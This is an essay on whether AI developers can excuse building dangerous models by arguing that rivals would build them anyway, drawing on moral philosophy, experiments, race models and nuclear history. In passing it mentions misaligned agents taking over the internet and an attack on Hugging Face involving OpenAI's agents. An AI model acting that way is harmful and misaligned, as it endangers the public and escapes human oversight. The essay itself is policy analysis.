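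Suppose two companies each release a model that could cause the same catastrophe. On Parfit's principle, neither can defend itself by pointing out that the danger would exist without its own model, because the public would have been safe if both had held back. The principle applies less clearly if the rival would build a model only if the first company didn't, and so never builds one. But several companies are building frontier models at the same time, so they can't all say that the others are only waiting to step in.

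In another of Parfit's cases, someone has already given the victim a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it, because the poisoner alone is responsible for the harm. A developer that hopes to limit the damage from reckless rivals might compare itself to this second person. The comparison works only if the rivals have made the danger unavoidable without the developer's help.

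People also excuse themselves by saying that their contribution is tiny. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they return a week later, and each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice losing one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. An engineer who writes a small part of the code for a dangerous model is in a similar position.

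Shelly Kagan went further in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), arguing that people in such cases are often wrong to think they make no difference. Suppose a shop orders another *N* chickens after every *N* sales. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1/*N* chance of triggering an order for *N* chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken to the shop's orders on average. Richard Yetter Chappell sets out this calculation in *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011).

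Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. For example, there may be no exact point at which catching one more fish from an overfished lake prevents the population from recovering. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious problems with Kagan's argument but didn't show that its conclusion was false.

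An AI catastrophe caused by one particular model would have a trigger, so Kagan's reasoning applies more easily to it than to the lake. Suppose a company's refusal has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a 2% risk of extinction. That risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so refusing would still prevent 160,000 deaths on average. The company would have to subtract the deaths it might cause by letting a more reckless developer take its place. A consequentialist therefore has to be almost certain that others would build the model anyway before treating the expected harm of going ahead as zero.

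Many consequentialists accept that building a dangerous system isn't wrong if someone else is certain to build it anyway. Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), considers someone surrounded by people who will bring about a bad outcome whatever that person does. He thinks there is no point in trying to cooperate with them, and that the fault lies with them. This reasoning covers a frontier developer only if its rivals are certain to build something at least as dangerous, at least as soon, and if the developer's example has no bad effects on anyone else. The usual claim that someone else would do it establishes only part of these demanding conditions.

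### Duties not to harm

Suppose a hired killer knows that the client has a second killer ready, so the victim will be dead by evening either way. Most people would still say that the first killer wronged the victim by shooting. Philosophers who believe in duties not to harm would say that both killers owe the victim a duty not to kill, and that one person's willingness to break a duty doesn't release anyone else from it. On this view, step 3 is false even if only one person ever acts.

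In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, John Forge extends the duty to suppliers, arguing that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means of harming people unless the harm is justified. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle to protect his country, and in old age he was distressed to see it used against peaceful people. Designing the rifle did not itself hurt anyone, but Forge points out that the whole purpose of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things. His principle applies whether or not another engineer would have designed an equally good rifle.

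A general-purpose AI model differs from a rifle because most of its uses are peaceful. Developers know that it might cause a catastrophe, but not that it will. Their most relevant duty is not to impose a serious risk on people without either their agreement or a fair system of rules that benefits them. Here too, a rival's readiness to impose the same risk doesn't change what the developer owes the public.

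Nefsky doubts that an appeal to duty is enough. She argues that defenders of Kantian and other non-consequentialist theories must also explain the point of refusing when it would achieve nothing. They might answer that by refusing, the hired killer avoids wronging the victim, even though the victim will still die. That answer is convincing for murder, but less so when someone would add only slightly to a danger that many others are creating.

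It is also harder to insist that a developer refuse if the rival's model would be far more dangerous. In Jim's case, shooting may be permissible partly because the captives beg him to do it. A developer might argue that the public would likewise choose the more careful company if it had to choose one. Perhaps it would, but many people would rather that neither company built the model. A single company can't give them that outcome, and it can't claim their agreement when nobody has asked them.

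### No reason to build

Even where the replacement argument succeeds, it shows only that building the model would do no additional harm, not that it would do any good. Parfit imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that someone else will certainly save the life. He thinks one should save the arm, because saving the life would make no difference.

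The same reasoning applies to cures, as it did in Jeff Clune's case for self-improving AI. If a company denies responsibility for the danger because someone else would have created it anyway, it can't take credit for cures that would also have arrived anyway. Its decision to build would then mostly affect who gets the money, the fame and the pleasure of discovery. George's salary mattered a great deal because his family was struggling, but the founder of a company worth billions can hardly claim the same need.

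Being replaceable can even be a reason to do something else. Parfit describes a hundred trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise their lift. Four people are already available, and a fifth could save ten other people elsewhere. The fifth should obviously go. By the same logic, a researcher who believes that rivals would build the same models has a reason to look for safety work that nobody else is doing.

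Leaders can avoid this difficulty by claiming that their company would do better than its replacement, for instance by making the model safer or finding cures sooner. Doing better would be a real reason to build, but leaders would need evidence for it beyond the rival's existence.

### When every developer relies on it

Two companies might both prefer to wait until the technology is safer, but each goes ahead because it is sure the other will. Each can then cite the other's conduct as proof that its prediction was right, but the predictions came true partly because both companies acted on them.

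Parfit discusses a simple problem with this structure. Two people each choose between two options. The best result comes if both choose the second option, and the next best if both choose the first. If they choose differently, the result is bad. When both choose the first, neither could have improved the result by switching alone, yet together they have missed the best one. Parfit thought it wasn't enough for each person to respond well to the other's choice. Each should also have asked whether they could do better together and, if possible, persuaded the other to switch.

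Chappell describes an "each/we dilemma", in which each person acts rightly by some moral theory but together they bring about something bad. He considers this a real problem for the theory, unlike its failure to stop people who never followed it and are simply determined to do harm. For AI leaders, then, much depends on why their rivals are building. A rival that would continue whatever happened is like Pedro. One that continues only because it expects everyone else to is making the same argument as the leader who cites that rival as a reason to build.

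Häggström likens the companies' behaviour to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, but Parfit warns that real situations with only two parties seldom fit that description. His example is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each might develop weapons in secret, but each could see what the other produced and deployed, and both faced similar choices repeatedly. Restraint by one could therefore affect what the other did later. AI companies also do much of their research in private but release their products in public. A leader who thinks a rival is unstoppable can test that belief, for instance by promising to stop if the rival does.

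### When people use the excuse

Economists have tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that refusing would make little difference. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had participants choose between 10 euros and saving a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment. When people decided alone, 45.9% took the money. In another condition, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In these pairs, 72.2% of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 75.9% were.

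In the larger market, a seller could think that a buyer would otherwise trade with someone else. Sellers facing a single buyer had no such excuse but were almost as willing to trade, so the excuse can't explain most of the increase. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the gap between individual and market decisions, but attributed it to participants making the choice repeatedly, not to the market itself.

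Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber examined the excuse more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants in groups of eight chose at the same time whether to take money, and if even one did, all eight of the group's mice died. A participant was therefore pivotal, meaning able to save the mice by refusing, only if the other seven also refused. If each of the others had a 46% chance of taking the money, roughly the rate among people deciding alone in the 2013 study, all seven would refuse only about 1.3% of the time (0.54⁷). Refusing would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for someone deciding alone. Participants in groups were more likely to take the money than people deciding alone about one mouse, and their beliefs about whether they were pivotal explained much of the difference.

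Bartling and Özdemir tested what they call the "replacement excuse" in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). Some participants could prevent a selfish act by refusing to do it, while others knew that someone else could do it instead. The possibility of replacement made participants more selfish only when no social norm clearly condemned the act as immoral.

These experiments measure when people use the excuse, not whether it is sound. If all eight members of a group take the money, each is right that refusing alone would not have saved any mice, but the mice still die. Bartling and Özdemir's result suggests that a clear norm against reckless development might make the excuse less tempting to AI developers. However, laboratory choices over small sums are weak evidence about executives with billions at stake.

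## Would stopping change what gets built, or how safely?

The replacement argument depends on the prediction that a rival would step in if one company stopped. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later says flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

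The reliability of this prediction depends on who stops. A chief executive might resign, a company might stop capability work, or several companies might stop together. Evidence that a board would quickly replace one chief executive is little help in predicting what would happen if every US developer stopped.

### If a chief executive resigns

When a chief executive leaves, the company keeps its computers, staff, investors and contracts. Frontier developers have lost important people before and carried on. OpenAI released ChatGPT within two years of losing Amodei, whose departure also led to a second company, Anthropic, making the same kind of model. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Google is still at the frontier.

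Neither man was running the company he left. The closest test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board could legally remove him, but it could not have stopped the staff from building AI elsewhere. However, the staff were siding with a leader who wanted to continue, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had asked them to stop.

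A resignation could still affect how dangerous the system is, because chief executives decide when to release or hold back a model. A board that has promised investors rapid growth is unlikely to appoint someone who wants to end capability work. If the departing leader was unusually cautious, the successor will probably be less cautious, as in the story of George and his zealous replacement.

This is a good reason for a cautious chief executive not to resign, but a much weaker reason to keep the company at its present speed, since a chief executive who stays can try to slow the work and find out whether the board objects.

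### If one company stops

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He had a reason to make the gaps sound small, because he was arguing that a six-week delay at Anthropic was a substantial sacrifice.

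Anthropic's history suggests he was about right. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model for about six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

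If the leading company stopped, a rival would probably reach the same level of capability a few months later. If a company in third place stopped, the leader's next model might arrive on the same day as it would have otherwise. In either case, rivals could speed up by hiring the company's researchers, winning its customers and renting the computers it no longer needed. They would also have one fewer competitor and one fewer set of products to learn from.

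Amodei has given reasons to think that even a few months could matter. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He also feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. On that timetable, three more months of safety work would be worth having. But a company that stops alone can't control how its rivals use the time, and they may use it to catch up.

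### If several companies stop

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter by staff at frontier developers, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If the leading companies stopped together, the delay would depend on how far behind the nearest developer outside the agreement was, rather than on the few months between the leaders. If the agreement covered every US company, that developer would probably be Chinese.

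Most estimates of China's distance from the frontier are close to Amodei's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Epoch counts from public release, and US companies often use their best models internally for months first. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months, and Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

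But these figures describe a race in which Chinese companies can follow American ones. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. They train on the output of US models, a practice called distillation, and can buy the same specialised training data months later at a much lower price. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That alone should give the US companies a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead roughly in half.

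If so, US companies that held back new models for an extra six months would also deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But there is little evidence for the distillation estimate, and US companies have recently made distillation harder. ChinaTalk also warns that Chinese companies' models seem closest to the frontier in writing software on their own, the skill a model most needs to help build its successor.

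A complete stop would go further than the policies ChinaTalk examines. Chinese companies could keep learning from US models already on sale, so they might reach today's US level in well under a year. After that, they would have nobody to follow and would have to advance with their own chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes China's present strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts being behind for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry, but tries to stay within one or two years of the US. Chinese companies might drop that strategy if they could take the lead, but they would still be short of chips.

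Those who want the United States to slow down usually propose less than a complete stop. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is its roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power, not a few months' lead in research. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The US company could therefore move some of that computing power from capability work to safety and still keep pace.

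Other supposed Chinese advantages may matter less than they seem. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is of little use without advanced chips. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If a leader says "not until we are further ahead" without saying how far, no evidence could show that the condition has been met.

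Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that if they slow by more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This is a serious worry. Even without accidents, an authoritarian government could use AI to entrench its power. But Amodei's reasoning justifies limiting the slowdown, not going as fast as possible, and it leaves room for months of delay.

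Delaying AI progress by a few months may not reduce the risk enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers a rule that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model for capability work. On generous assumptions, Lifland's group expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead is shorter than that, so a stop of that length would probably have to include China.

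### Does a careful company make the outcome safer?

Leaders who say a rival would be more reckless are claiming that their own company makes the outcome safer. This can be true, but a company that keeps competing may also make its rivals more dangerous.

Suppose that one system turns out to be decisive, meaning that its success or failure settles whether there is a catastrophe. Four quantities then matter:

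- s is the chance that the careful company builds the decisive system.
- r_c is the risk of catastrophe if it does.
- r_o is the risk from its rivals if the company stops and one of them builds the system.
- a is the risk that the company's competition adds to theirs, for instance by making them hurry.

If the company stops, the total risk is r_o. If it stays, it builds the system with probability s, and a rival builds it with probability 1 − s. The total risk is then

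s × r_c + (1 − s) × (r_o + a).

Staying is safer if this is less than r_o. Multiplying out and cancelling r_o from both sides leaves the condition

s × (r_o − r_c) > (1 − s) × a.

The left side is the expected benefit of the careful company winning, and the right side is the damage the company does if it loses.

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of building the decisive system, with a 10% risk if it does, and its rivals' risk would be 20% if it stopped. The company's lower risk would then reduce the total risk by 3 percentage points (0.3 × 10). But its competition could also make its rivals less safe, and they have a 70% chance of building the system first. Staying therefore helps only if that competition adds less than about 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.7) to the rivals' risk. Adding 2 points would still lower the total risk from 20% to 18.4%, while adding 6 would raise it to 21.2%.

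These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured any of the four quantities. With the rivals' risk held at 20%, the table shows the largest value of a, in percentage points, at which staying does no harm.

| Chance that the company builds the decisive system | Its own risk is 5% | Its own risk is 10% | Its own risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
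| 50% | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A company that is unlikely to win can do very little to make its rivals worse. It can improve its chances by moving faster, but this tends to put more pressure on rivals and may make its own system riskier too.

The argument also depends on the careful company being considerably safer than the others, and the evidence for that is mixed. The worst incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's agents. Amodei concedes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he noted that companies broadly share training and alignment techniques, which may "fail in a correlated way". If the shared techniques are the main weakness, r_c and r_o will be close, however conscientious one company's staff are.

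The inequality leaves out the value of delay. Suppose the company's exit would postpone the decisive system by six months, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The rivals' risk would fall from 20% to about 19% by the time they finished. With that lower figure, the most the company could add to its rivals' risk before staying became the riskier choice would drop from 4.3 percentage points to about 2.8. But people whom AI might have saved would die during those six months.

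It also treats every catastrophe as equally bad and assumes that a single system decides everything. Someone who fears a Chinese dictatorship as much as extinction would have to add that danger to r_o, which strengthens the case for staying.

### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how much competition might add to the danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

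Unlike a single cautious planner, teams also care who wins. A team's enmity, e, is 0 if it would be equally happy whether it or a rival succeeded, and 1 if it would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *e* times the team's safety level. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own level. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

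With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If one of the five dropped out, it would fall to 75%. These figures suggest that a company can make the others less careful just by taking part, though they aren't forecasts.

Caution also lowers a team's chance of winning. In the example with five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.2. If one team chose complete safety while the other four stayed at 0.2, it would win only about one race in 15,600, so a company that careful would have almost no chance of building the decisive system itself. Real companies may lose less by being careful. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so better precautions might sometimes have saved it time.

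Adding another team doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams have much reason to skimp on safety. When capability matters a great deal, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

Frontier developers know a lot about one another because they release products, so the version in which every team knows every other team's capability may fit them better. In that version, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 1, the second team is 0.1 behind the leader and the third is 0.3 behind. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the second team dropped out, the leader would raise it to 0.3, and the risk would fall from 90% to 70%.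 If the third team dropped out instead, nothing would change. A company close behind the leader therefore does the most to lower the leader's safety level, and companies a few months apart are in roughly that position.

Enmity between teams also raises the risk. In the simplest version with five teams, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. This should trouble leaders who justify speed by calling a rival's victory a catastrophe. They may be right about the rival, but a company that believes this has more reason to take risks, and so does a rival that believes the same about it.

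Fear of a catastrophe might not hold everyone back. *Racing to the Precipice* treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory when enmity between competitors is at its maximum, which may understate how much companies want to avoid a disaster. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the players go ahead however large the catastrophe is. Normally, an investor has more reason to wait when a mistake would be more costly. When the disaster would hit everyone and the winner gains a large advantage, a player who waits may suffer the same disaster anyway and lose that advantage as well.

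That is the replacement argument in mathematical form, and it has the same weak point, which is that it treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives up some safety for speed and makes rivals more likely to race.

### The record of the "race to the top"

Amodei claims that Anthropic's example makes other companies safer, which would mean that a < 0 in the inequality. If he is right, and Anthropic is at least as safe as its rivals, staying lowers the risk even if Anthropic never builds the decisive system.

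Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within a year. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason. Amodei also reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles.

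The clearest recent case is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check its safety practices. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to using them, without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. In his review of Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz praises both companies but adds that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

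In an interview published by Singju Post as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had often, though "not always", caused other companies to follow it, and that it sometimes followed them. His evidence from recruitment is also weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices to seem a good fit, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits.

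Companies do copy each other's safety practices, but this reduces the danger only as far as the practices work. Evaluators can report that a company broke its own rules, but they can't provide a method for aligning superintelligence, because nobody has one. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", though they are the "top" that other companies are supposed to race towards. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, because it is doing both itself.

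Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission. The months it spent holding back Mythos are evidence for this, but they don't show how much faster its rivals moved because Anthropic existed.

No one has measured how much competition from a careful AI company leads less careful ones to cut corners. One commenter in the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thinks the effect is real but not large. The commenter argues that a strong competitor makes a company more willing to cut corners, but that even a company with no fear of extinction has ordinary reasons to delay a faulty product. This is an informed guess, but the effect is plausible.

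Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit that works on safe AI, rejects the claim that any company must get there first. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that researchers have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he objects to the overall effect, so a list of good safety practices doesn't answer his objection.

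Coxon objects to the race itself and to how people inside the companies have come to see it. In a statement that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. That may be sensible for an engineer who can't change the company's course, but it is a poor way for a chief executive to reason, because the chief executive's own decisions are part of the race.

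In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore reduce the added speed by letting a rival go ahead, and still keep some of its influence. If *Racing to the Precipice* is a good guide, Anthropic would have to fall well behind, because a close second would still push the leader to skimp on safety.

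## What did earlier scientists do when they faced this choice?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also thought they were racing a more dangerous rival. Two German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build a bomb, had fled the Nazis. They feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. By the end of 1944 it was becoming clear that he would not, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, but nearly all the project's scientists kept working on the bomb.

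### When the German threat disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, was the exception. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalled his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year, Rotblat concluded that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, no other scientist left Los Alamos for moral reasons during the war.

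Rotblat talked with colleagues about why they stayed, before he announced his decision and long afterwards. Their most common reason was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all these people among a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

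This is one man's recollection after forty years, and someone who left may judge those who stayed too harshly. But Rotblat was also critical of himself, writing that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division and stayed, gave similar evidence at a 1954 hearing. He said he had paid little attention to the moral questions during the war because "we had a job to do and a very hard one" (transcript in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

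Waiting for the test left very little time for the debate. The scientists exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

Rotblat's departure had little chance of influencing anyone. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover argues that a principled refusal can change other people's minds, but this can happen only if they hear about it, as they usually do when researchers resign from AI companies today.

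For some of those who stayed, the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the rival. The physicist Edward Teller told the Academy of Achievement that scientists at Los Alamos had feared the Nazis, but had in fact made sure that the United States got the bomb before the Soviet Union. He also said that American success had shown that a bomb was possible, and that the Soviets caught up in only four years. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that without the American bomb the Soviets would not have had one nearly as soon. He thought that its success and prestige, along with what Soviet spies had learned, had made the weapon a much higher priority for them. Oppenheimer called this a conjecture, but if he was right, a project that began as a defence against Germany helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner.

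### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about scientific temptation concerned the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb, which Teller had long wanted to build. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US government against a crash programme to build it. All eight members present agreed, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead anyway.

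At that point nobody had a workable design. By 1951 Teller and others had found one, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He explained why in April 1954, when a government board was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that when people come across something "technically sweet", they build it first and leave the argument over its use until it works. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He doubted that the committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if its members had known what they knew by early 1951. Three days later he told the board that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

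Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, not necessarily defending it. He was also answering an accusation that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress how readily he had dropped his opposition. But he had said something similar to a friendlier audience, the scientists at Los Alamos, in a speech on 2 November 1945 that the laboratory has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. In the Nuclear Museum's text, he listed the reasons people gave for building the atomic bomb. One was that the United States offered the best chance of a reasonable outcome, and AI leaders now argue much the same about their own companies. He said he believed all these reasons, but that the real reason was that building it was "an organic necessity".

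Oppenheimer changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb partly out of curiosity, but also because if American scientists could find an elegant design, Soviet scientists probably could too. He testified that if his committee had had the later technical knowledge, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. The discovery therefore made the work more attractive and strengthened the replacement argument. A scientist in that position might sincerely believe he had changed his mind because of the rival, when the main reason was the appeal of the physics.

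Bethe resisted the attraction for a while. In October 1949 Teller invited him to work on the hydrogen bomb and impressed him with new technical ideas. Bethe then talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would be like. They agreed that even the winners would lose what they were fighting for, and Bethe turned Teller down. He changed his mind when the Korean War broke out the following June, and spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos during a critical stage of the work. Two years later he told the board that "maybe I have done the wrong thing".

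Before he joined, Bethe had favoured allowing six months to a year for another attempt at an agreement with the Soviets that neither country would build the weapon. He thought countries would find it easier to give up something that didn't yet exist, and that America's atomic bombs would protect it even if the Soviets used the time to get ahead. The government didn't try this, so nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed.

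### Could a nuclear test set fire to the air?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could destroy all life on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Bethe calculated that such a chain reaction was extremely unlikely. But as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the Trinity test went ahead without anyone having measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

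The best-known version of the calculation is a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Because they lacked measurements, they deliberately overstated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy.

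Even on these assumptions, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest, at more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air in a real nuclear explosion at a few million degrees.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still couldn't exclude a more complicated way for the air to keep burning. They ended by writing that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the three had assumed.

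Häggström compares this ending with OpenAI's similar caveat about GPT-4, and argues that in both cases people went ahead without knowing it was safe. He gets the order of events wrong, because the warning dates from 1946 and the test took place in 1945. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe insisted that the question was "absolutely clear" before the test. The missing measurements suggest that he was a little too confident, though a calculation based on worst-case assumptions can be convincing without exact data. Häggström is right that a few scientists decided on everyone's behalf that the argument was good enough.

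Compton may have believed that even the fear of Hitler did not justify a serious risk of extinction. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. In her account, he also said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, so the number deserves little trust, though she may still have reported the sentiment correctly.

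AI developers can't yet offer a safety argument as strong as the physicists'. Teller feared a specific reaction, and known physics limited how fast it could go. No comparable equation shows how capable a model can become before alignment fails.

### Three cases of restraint

Biologists have agreed several times to hold back. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

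The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. As far as anyone knows, university researchers complied throughout. But the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme in the same years, and its scientists later used the new methods.

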